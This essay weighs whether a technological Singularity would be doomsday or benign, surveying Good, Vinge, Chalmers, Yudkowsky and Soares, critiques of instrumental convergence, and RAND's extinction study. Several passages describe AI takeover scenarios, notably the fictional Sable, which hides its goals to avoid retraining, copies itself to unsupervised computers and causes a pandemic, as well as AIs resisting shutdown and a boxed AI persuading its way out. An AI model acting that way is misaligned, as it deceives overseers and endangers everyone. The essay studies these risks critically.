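# Whether the Singularity would be a doomsday or a benign shift in power between humans and technology

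## What the Singularity is, and what would count as doomsday or as benign

The Singularity is the supposed point at which artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself until it far exceeds human ability and the future becomes impossible to foresee. People have asked whether it would turn out well for humans for as long as the idea has existed. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) predicted that a machine good enough to design better machines would set off an "explosion", after which machines would take over every problem of science and technology and nobody would need to work. He wrote that this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation. The important thing, he thought, was to give them the aim of serving people. Later writers have forecast both outcomes and many in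 between. Comparing these forecasts requires some idea of what is supposed to happen and what would count as a good outcome.

### Good's machine that designs machines

The argument took its lasting form six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which drew on talks Good had given from 1962 onwards. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than its makers could, its successor would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and the term now refers to a feedback loop in which each generation of AI builds a more capable one, faster than the last.

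Good was not a pessimist. He opens by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more probable than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, which was wrong, and that it would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a better guess. He declined to speculate about later machines because ultraintelligent designers would choose the principles. His best-known claim is that people would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The intelligence explosion could happen even if the machine were not docile, but the good outcome depends on that condition.

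### Vinge and the end of the human era

The word "singularity" goes back to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recorded in 1958, but von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress. The computer scientist and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge tied the word to minds greater than ours. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes: a computer that "wakes up", a large computer network that wakes up together with its users, computer interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.

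Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that change would be fast. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, because each adaptation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can run experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals, and that our models of the future would then become useless.

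Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence of his idea, which was that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge also doubted that anyone could confine such a machine. He compared it to a person locked in a house, with only a limited data link to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set them free. He didn't think building rules into the machine's mind would work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than a rival without them, and competition would favour the rival. He expected bans to fail for the same reason, since anyone who obeyed one would fall behind those who did not.

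Vinge thought physical extinction was possible, though perhaps not the most frightening outcome, and asked readers to think of the different ways people treat animals. He could also picture a willing servant with a thousand times its owner's abilities, and a universe full of benevolent gods. He offered analogies for each of these futures but no argument for ranking them.

### Chalmers's premises

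The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the reasoning as a chain of premises, so that an opponent has to say which link breaks. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In paraphrase:

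1. People will create AI before long, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, unless a defeater intervenes.

Chalmers cautiously defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a general loss of interest, or a decision to forbid the work.

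He gives two arguments for human-level AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate such machines. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. The step to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training.

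The step to AI++ is Good's argument written as a mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than its creator, and let δ be the ratio of its intelligence to its creator's. If every system AIₙ can build a successor AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it by at least the factor δ, intelligence grows without limit. With δ at 1.1, a gain of 10 per cent a generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If instead a gain of 10 per cent allows only 5 per cent at the next generation, then 2.5, and so on, intelligence levels off about a fifth above where it began.

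Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle of this kind, but he thinks the proportionality thesis has some plausibility. He reasons that the gap in intelligence between Alan Turing and an average person is small on any scale that also includes mice, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. But one comparison among humans is weak evidence for a law that has to hold far above the human range. The history of hardware also supports the thesis less than one might expect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had claimed that roughly constant design effort doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, but the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by David Thorstad counters that the effort kept growing during that time.

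The speed explosion is a second, logically separate mechanism. Suppose AI systems do the work of making processors faster, and processing speed doubles after every two years of work as they experience time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years, within which speed passes every finite value. Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers grants, but it may allow speeds far beyond ours. The sum converges only because each doubling takes less time than the one before. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth towards a true vertical asymptote is impossible unless the time per generation rapidly approaches zero.

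Chalmers shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it, rather than a single quantity called intelligence. He finds such a rise more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. So the argument could be sound and still leave open whether anyone would be better off.

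It also leaves the machines' values open. On the view Chalmers associates with David Hume, a system of any intelligence could have any goals. On Immanuel Kant's view, a fully rational being is also moral, so if intelligence correlates with rationality, an explosion of intelligence would bring an explosion of morality. Chalmers leans towards Hume without being certain. If Hume is right, a good outcome depends on someone giving the machines good values and on those values surviving many generations of redesign.

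### A conditional question

The question of whether a Singularity would be doomsday or benign arises only if one happens, and it may not. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway self-improvement would follow, because being good at a task differs from being good at improving at it, and because gains in AI have tended to shrink after an easy start. His main example, that human researchers had made all the advances in deep learning and the systems themselves had made none, describes the field in 2016.

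Chalmers thought a Singularity was most likely to be prevented by people or machines that lacked the will to bring it about or actively opposed it. Vinge, by contrast, held that competition would defeat any attempt to stop. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point about this, they sided with Vinge. They thought the American government would not block the work, for fear that a foreign power would finish it first. The philosopher Vincent Müller observes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that even someone who thinks a Singularity very improbable has a reason to keep considering it, since that person could be mistaken and the stakes are very high.

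### Four terms

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, roughly what Chalmers calls AI++. Such a system would be far better than the best chemists at chemistry, the best diplomats at negotiation, and the best people in nearly every other field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

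An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools and with little supervision. For example, a system told to get someone to Vienna by Friday is acting as an agent if it compares routes, buys the ticket and rebooks when a strike is announced. A program that only answers a question about train times is not an agent.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. The standard warning, which Müller cites, is the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for. In a subtler example from Chalmers, people ask a superintelligence to make sure their values are fulfilled, and it does so by changing their values.

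"Power over" someone is the capacity to impose one's will on them, whether or not one uses it. A landlord who can evict a tenant overnight has this power even if he never does so. The political philosopher Philip Pettit uses the word "domination" for being subject to such power without controlling it. "Power to" is the capacity to get things done. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales draws on both notions to ask what it would mean for AI to gain power and for humans to lose it. After a Singularity, people might be able to cure any disease and visit other planets while still being subject to an AI that could impose its will on them.

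### The welfare test and the power test

Two tests sort the possible outcomes. An outcome passes the welfare test if people would live and fare well. It passes the power test if nothing, including other people, could override people's choices without their control. A court can overrule citizens, but they can appeal and can vote to change the law. Similarly, a machine that enforces rules people can amend need not fail the power test. Bales mentions the case of a group that uses AI to seize power for itself. That outcome would fail the power test for most of humanity, even though humans would still be in charge.

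A doomsday outcome is human extinction, or a permanent loss of control that leaves people badly off. In a benign shift in power, machines decide and do far more than they do now, but people fare well and nothing can override them at will. An outcome is neither if people fare well but something can override them at will, or if they fare badly even though nothing can.

| Outcome | Welfare test | Power test |
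|---|---|---|
| Machines wipe out humanity | Fails | Fails |
| Machines keep people as well-kept pets | Passes | Fails |
| People keep control and misuse it | Fails | Passes |
| People and machines share control, and people fare well | Can pass | Can pass |

Extinction also fails the power test because, although the dead have no choices left to override, whatever killed them overrode all the choices they had. The misuse row covers only cases where people decide together, by procedures they accept, to do something ruinous, such as altering the climate in a way that wrecks the harvests, and remain free to reverse it. If one faction can force its will on the rest, the outcome fails the power test as well.

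People disagree most about the pet row, because some would gladly accept that outcome. A dog with a good owner eats well and sees a vet, but the owner decides whether it breeds and when it dies. Chalmers's case of altered values belongs in this row at best. People whom a machine has made content might pass the welfare test, depending on what we mean by welfare, but the machine has overridden them more thoroughly than imprisonment could.

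Chalmers lists four possible outcomes for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Inferiority under machines that value human happiness above everything else matches the pet row, and he would much prefer people to be the machines' peers. Isolation, with humans and machines in separate worlds, could fail the power test even if it felt like independence, because the test is about capacity and a superintelligence that leaves people alone this century may be able to interfere in the next. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. That could pass both tests for those who take part, provided no enhanced mind ends up with power over the others.

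## The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

Vinge thought physical extinction possible but gave no argument for ranking it above his other futures. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it is the most likely outcome. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. In their view, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes it, people lose control of the machine by default. They do not claim that a safe superintelligence is impossible in principle.

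### From training to extinction in four steps

Much of the book consists of parables. Without them, the argument goes like this:

1. Training selects for behaviour and does not install chosen goals. Engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line. They set up a neural network containing hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers or more, and an automatic procedure nudges those numbers, over and over, towards outputs that score better. Whatever inner drives happen to produce high scores survive, and nobody can yet read them off the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and ended up with a species that invents calorie-free sweeteners and contraceptives.
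2. Most goals favour self-preservation and gathering resources. Whatever a machine wants, it will usually get more of it if it keeps running and has more energy, materials and computers. This is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to adopt the same means.
3. A far more capable party wins a conflict. A beginner cannot foresee the moves of the best chess program but can foresee who will win. In the same way, people may be unable to say how a superintelligence would defeat them, and that inability does not protect them.
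4. The first failure cannot be corrected. Engineers usually learn from accidents. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would prevent the repair, so methods that engineers had tested only on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a stronger one. The book compares this to a space probe, which nobody can bring back to the workshop after launch.

None of these steps requires malice. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

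The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the conclusion as certain, but an argument that depends on four steps rarely justifies certainty. If each step independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent. That is much lower than the title implies, though still an appalling risk. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say but similarly complains that the book proves a fair bit less than it states.

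The middle part of the book tells a story of how these steps might happen. A fictional company called Galvanic builds a reasoning system, Sable, and sets it to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Sable has picked up goals that Galvanic never intended, and it hides them because it works out that the company would train them away if it noticed. It gets a copy of itself onto computers that nobody supervises, makes money, and recruits people who mostly don't know whom they are working for. Because it still depends on human industry, it waits. Sable then causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors relying on AI for labour and medicine, and machines gradually take over the work it had needed people to do. Finally it uses the planet's matter and energy for its own purposes, and nobody survives.

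The story makes the argument easier to picture, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer it as a forecast of the details. It is not evidence for any of the steps, because they decide when each safeguard fails.

### What training leaves inside a machine

Good small-scale evidence supports the first step, and Thorstad (2026), a critic of the doom argument, collects some of it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. That reward measured the wrong thing, but agents have also learned the wrong lesson from a sound reward. One that had learned to open chests with keys also learned to seek the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees as fast as it could in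 places with many trees, and it stripped the forest when it moved somewhere new.

Thorstad objects that misalignment would have to be extreme to cause extinction. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't kill anyone. To cause extinction, a system would have to give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value something else so highly that the gain outweighed the loss. He knows of no example of misaligned goals close to this severe, and many of the known examples involve very simple systems. He also expects the problem to shrink as training covers more situations.

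In a famous example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives tumours to every living person in order to run trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would do this if it were a superintelligent computer with the same single aim. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

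The refusal is evidence against an older worry that machines would misread their instructions by taking them literally, but it is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares. They expect a superintelligence to understand human morality very well, and they doubt that it would care. Training rewards good answers to hypothetical questions, so a machine that cares and a machine that merely knows what to say would both give them. Better evidence comes from how AI agents behave when they have real tools and a reason to cheat, which a later section covers.

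The comparison with evolution is loose. Natural selection could act only on genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself, whereas a training procedure adjusts the network directly, millions of times. Selection also could not intervene when humans discovered contraception, but engineers can watch a system, change its training or throw it away. In this respect they are more like dog breeders, who have turned a dangerous animal into a family pet. Humans have not clearly failed by evolution's standard either, since there are more than eight billion of them.

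But dog breeders never had to deal with a dog smarter than themselves, and they had thousands of years to cull their mistakes. Evolution is also a single case. It shows that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but we can't infer from it how often this happens or how large the difference will be.

How far an AI's values can safely differ from human values matters just as much. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on AI risk, gave his critique of the book the title *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*; 80,000 Hours lists it among the critiques in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. The crude methods of step one would almost certainly get everyone killed if a machine has to share human values nearly exactly, but they might be good enough if it only has to give solid weight to leaving people alive and free.

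### Whether most goals lead to taking everything

The second step goes back to two theses from Bostrom's (2012) *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which is close to the view Chalmers associates with Hume. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means are useful for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He argued that even a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and get rid of anyone who might interfere.

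Thorstad objects that this argument conflates three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. A catastrophe would follow only if the third were true. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries. A state may seek power without wanting to destroy every rival, because it may care at least somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

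This shows that the argument needs the first step as well as the second. A person who values other people's welfare has a reason not to rob them, and a machine with similar values would have one too. The first step was meant to settle whether a machine would have such values.

#### Gallow's random desires

Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia. In line with Bostrom's argument, he assumes that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks whether rationality alone would make some choices more likely than others.

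Each way the world might turn out, W, gets a number D(W) for how much Sia wants it. The value of an act A to her is then

EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability she gives to W if she does A. Gallow assumes that we expect her to want every world equally, that our uncertainty is symmetric around that expectation, and that learning how she feels about one world tells us nothing about how she feels about another. If she has just two options, it follows that she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are.

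With three or more options, a small bias appears. If our uncertainty about each D(W) follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, our uncertainty about EU(A) has a standard deviation of σ√(Σ P_A(W)²). This equals σ for an act with a certain outcome, and half of σ for an act that might lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. The value of the first act is more likely to be extreme, so that act is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. Sia therefore leans towards acts that leave less to chance. In Gallow's example with three options, the probabilities of Sia choosing each one are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, a bias too weak to count as a relentless drive.

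This bias need not favour survival, because if Sia is very disruptive, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her. Gallow finds two further biases, towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later, but none towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking as such. He concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that it is a mistake to think rational agents will tend to preserve their goals.

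Gallow's result depends heavily on the assumption that how much Sia values one world is independent of how much she values any other. Real goals relate worlds to one another. An agent that likes paperclips will value a world with a million and one of them slightly more than a world with a million, so it always has a use for more wire. If Sia values worlds at random, she has no quantity to want more of, so unsurprisingly she has little interest in collecting things. Training also doesn't draw goals at random, so neither side can rely on the calculation.

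Gallow shows that disaster does not follow from ignorance about a machine's desires, but that ignorance is no reason to feel safe either. He proves that when Sia, a machine whose desires are unknown, has n options in a realistic decision, the probability that she chooses any given one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If she had four options and one were to remove humanity, she would have at least a 12.5 per cent chance of choosing it, and nobody would want to switch her on.

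#### Compared with what?

Bostrom's argument, as Sharadin reconstructs it in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, rests on the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligence might have. On Sharadin's definition, doing A rather than B promotes a goal if success is more likely given A than given B. He makes the comparison explicit because he finds that the usual baselines, such as doing nothing, give absurd results. Suppose that someone will get a job only if they do nothing. Doing nothing is then the only way to get the job, but it doesn't count as promoting that goal, because it doesn't raise the chance of success above what it would be if they did nothing.

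On this reading, Bostrom's premise is incomplete because it omits what the machine would otherwise do. Gallow gives the example of a Sia who wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Acquiring a mountain range would only delay the milk. Sharadin thinks that even when there are reasons to acquire extreme resources, they are likely to be very weak.

The milk example works because the goal has an end. Someone who wants as many digits of pi as possible never finishes, so gathering resources first beats most of the alternatives. The second step is therefore much stronger for open-ended goals than for limited ones, and it matters a great deal which kind training tends to produce. Companies have some reason to prefer limited goals because they want systems to finish jobs, but they also want systems to make money, which is a goal with no natural end.

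#### A proof about shutdown

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put convergence on power on a mathematical footing, and Thorstad explains their result with a toy world. On its first move, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Each room has several positions the agent can move between. Shutdown has only one, and the agent stays there forever. Every position s carries a reward R(s), and Turner and colleagues define the power that a position gives the agent as

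Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from s onwards, γ is a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit. Power in this sense is an agent's ability to get whatever it might want.

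Across all possible ways of shuffling the rewards among the positions, entering a room is best more often than shutting down, because the rooms have more positions where a high reward can land. Turner and colleagues infer that agents would generally stop people from switching them off if they could, and conjecture that agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad argues that the proof does not adequately support the conjecture. The theorem concerns staying switched on, which matters once a machine is already working against people and they try to turn it off. It does not show that the machine would work against them in the first place. An agent that wanted to help humanity would also seek power in Turner's sense, because the ability to achieve one's goals is useful for good goals too.

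One of his objections replaces the toy world's single shutdown position with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless positions where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting of positions, most agents should now choose Dreamland, so engineers could make machines safe by telling them about it. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that a thousand ways of counting sheep are no better than one, then the number of positions is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

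We also learn little about an actual agent by shuffling its rewards. Many possible value systems favour crime, but upbringing makes people unlikely to hold them, so it isn't luck when someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Thorstad thinks training could do the same for machines, even if it is far from perfect.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He doubts that the claim has much predictive value, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. But he finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This exception is awkward for the sceptics, because those are the agents Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about.

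#### Why indifference could be enough

Soares's current version of the argument relies less on AIs wanting power than on their neglect of humans. He told CNN, in a story Scripps News ran as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* in September 2026, that escaped AIs would make the world unsurvivable for humans if they had some goal that more computers would serve and no interest in keeping a habitat for people. In Bostrom's paperclip example, which Gulf News retells in *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*, a machine ordered to make as many paperclips as possible likewise converts the Earth into factories without any ill will.

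This answers the objection that a machine would need a motive for murder. It does not resolve the philosophers' objections, because complete indifference is itself a strong assumption about what training produces. A superintelligence that cared about people even slightly could leave them the Earth and build its computers elsewhere in the solar system, with only a modest setback to its plans. People might still not be free. A machine that cared only a little, and about a distorted version of human welfare, might keep them as pets, which would pass the welfare test but not the power test.

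### Whether the more capable side must win

Scientists have objected mostly to the third step. Their objections became much more frequent in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone.

Walsh, who also doubts runaway self-improvement, thinks the paperclip story wrongly equates intelligence with power. According to The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, he expects that a very capable AI would run into planning permissions, lawsuits and public anger long before it had remade the planet. This is a good objection to scenarios in which the AI acts openly, but it doesn't apply to Sable, which acts in secret.

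Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, compared an AI creating a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings down the whole thing. He told CNN that if it were simple, drug design would be very easy. He also pointed out that laws and supply-chain controls already keep chemical weapons rare, although their designs are public. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about advanced AI, replied that a superintelligence could trick a person into doing the physical work. Soares suggested that it might use an automated laboratory instead.

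These replies explain how an AI could act without hands, but not how it would overcome the difficulty of the work itself. Many biological outcomes can't be calculated in advance, so even a more intelligent experimenter has to wait for the experiment. Vinge's argument that fast minds can replace trial and error with simulation would have to hold for living cells, and so far it holds only partly.

There is a similar dispute over nuclear weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and notes that the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, had to arrive on a USB drive. Walsh argues the opposite from the same case, because the worm did get in. According to a 2025 RAND report quoted in Gulf News, AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because of safeguards in command systems,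 but this could change if AI becomes part of the decision-making chain. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, thinks the main danger remains the weapons themselves.

Soares considers most of this irrelevant. He is worried about a machine that could start from almost nothing and build better weapons than ours, by methods nobody has thought of. Xing calls this sort of appeal "handwaving" and says it may be enough for a debate, but policy needs a chain of physical evidence. Khlaaf objects that nobody could prove such a claim wrong, and Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make the same objection in the title of their critique of the book, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

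The charge is fair about the method of killing but less fair about the whole argument, because experiments can test whether training produces unintended goals and whether systems resist shutdown. One weakness of the chess comparison is that it assumes an equal start. People trust a chess program to beat a beginner because it has won countless games from that position, but even a strong program can lose to an amateur if it starts without its queen and rooks. Humanity would start with a large advantage because it controls the power stations, factories and armies. How much extra intelligence would make up for that is an open question, and there are no past conflicts of this kind to learn from.

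Others question the motives behind the warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the scenarios science fiction that helps the leading laboratories recruit. Recruitment may explain why some companies tolerate the warnings, but that motive hardly applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want those companies to stop trying to build superintelligence.

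### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study in 2025 that looked for the physical evidence Xing asks for. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to. They counted a scenario as extinction only if everyone died, so the collapse of civilisation was not enough.

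They looked at three kinds of threat:

| Threat | What Vermeer's team concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Catastrophic, but very probably not extinction, even if an AI could launch every warhead in existence |
| Engineered pandemics | A plausible extinction threat, if the AI could also reach the communities that would isolate themselves |
| Climate change | Not an extinction threat through carbon dioxide, but possible through much more potent industrial gases |

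People are hard to exterminate because they are numerous and live almost everywhere. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of them would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

The team also concluded that an AI could succeed only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept going without human support after society had begun to collapse. None of the scenarios could happen by accident, and each would be immensely difficult to carry out. But the team could not rule extinction out, and Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without intending to.

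The last requirement is the furthest from being met. An AI that killed its power-plant workers today would soon lose power. Soares worries that robots able to build factories and more robots could meet this requirement, and he thinks people could pass the point of no return without noticing. Elon Musk has promised such robots but has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling even the first ones. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the International AI Safety Report's 2026 finding that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

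Vermeer and Soares disagree mainly about Vermeer's first requirement, that the AI adopt extinction as an objective. An AI that covers the planet with computers and power plants kills people as a consequence of pursuing a different objective. The three threats that RAND examined are all ways of attacking people or their climate, so they don't cover an industrial expansion that leaves people no room. Such an expansion would need far more machinery than exists now, so the study's conclusions about the near future can stand. They apply less to a world that already has a superintelligence and a robotic economy.

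The RAND study also assesses extinction, which is a stricter standard than doomsday. If a machine killed nearly everyone and ruled the survivors permanently, that would be a doomsday but not extinction by RAND's definition.

### Only one chance

If the fourth step holds, humanity could not recover from a mistake it might otherwise have survived. A review in Lawfare says that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last question matters most here. If capability grows gradually, weaker systems will fail first, in ways that people can survive and engineers can learn from. If an intelligence explosion carries a system from harmless to unstoppable within weeks, engineers will have no such failures to study beforehand.

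Time alone may not be enough, because a system that is too weak to win has a reason to behave well until it is stronger, as Sable does. Thorstad accepts that misaligned goals may be hard to detect, because researchers still struggle to interpret these systems and a machine that wanted to disempower people would gain nothing by saying so. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave. A gradual rise in capability does give people a chance to see bad behaviour, which is more informative.

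Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should take the risk, and MIRI offers a draft treaty alongside its online answers to the book's critics. Vermeer draws the opposite conclusion from his own study. He would invest in safety research, reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and improve pandemic monitoring, but he would not give up the benefits of AI to avoid a catastrophe he considers highly uncertain. His measures would be worth taking even if AI never attacked people. They would do little against a machine that invents its own methods, and Yudkowsky and Soares think any machine we fought would do that.

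A failure might also be impossible to correct even if humans and machines never fight. Of the scenarios Walsh ranks, he considers one without a hostile machine the most probable. In it, people slowly undermine their own societies with AI's help, through lost jobs, misinformation, political division and the replacement of friends by artificial companions.

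## The argument that people would lose power gradually

People could lose control of the future even if no machine ever turned against them. The scenario Walsh considers most probable is one version of this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a more general one, in which firms, governments and audiences choose AI over people for one task after another. Each choice may be sensible for whoever makes it, but together the choices leave people with little influence over the institutions they live under.

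The argument starts from two reasons why large institutions serve people. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing which companies to buy from. The second is that institutions need people. A company has to pay its workers enough to keep them, a government needs taxpayers with incomes, and an army needs soldiers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate the second reason because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That need would disappear if AI supplied the labour and judgement, and they expect the deliberate controls to weaken too, since a vote or a boycott counts for more when it comes from someone others depend on.

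Incremental progress in AI would be enough for people to lose power gradually, even without a Singularity. An intelligence explosion would mainly leave them less time to notice.

### The economy, culture and the state

Most people's economic power comes from selling their work. If one company replaces its accountants with cheaper AI, its competitors have to do the same or charge more. Companies face the same pressure to automate decisions, because a bank that has a person read every loan application is slower than one that doesn't. As wages become a smaller share of all income, most people account for a smaller share of spending, and producers turn to other buyers, such as companies that want chips and electricity.

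People may lose influence before AI agents can replace them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, argues that workers will probably first compete with other people who have AI assistants. If the teams that leave most of the judgement to the AI also get the most done, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values, even while people are nominally in charge of it.

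Culture has depended on living people to spread ideas, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to run out of them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit weakens once AI systems write much of what people read and hear, and begin to exchange ideas with one another. An ideology that was bad for people could then flourish without human followers.

The state needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or similar sources and so have less reason to bargain with their citizens over taxes. Soldiers matter because governments have fallen when troops refused to fire on a crowd. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will come to see AI as faster and potentially cheaper than human operators, until keeping the humans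 seems irresponsible. It also points out that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past, and doubts whether AI-run weapons would allow anyone to disobey.

### A state that stops living on wages

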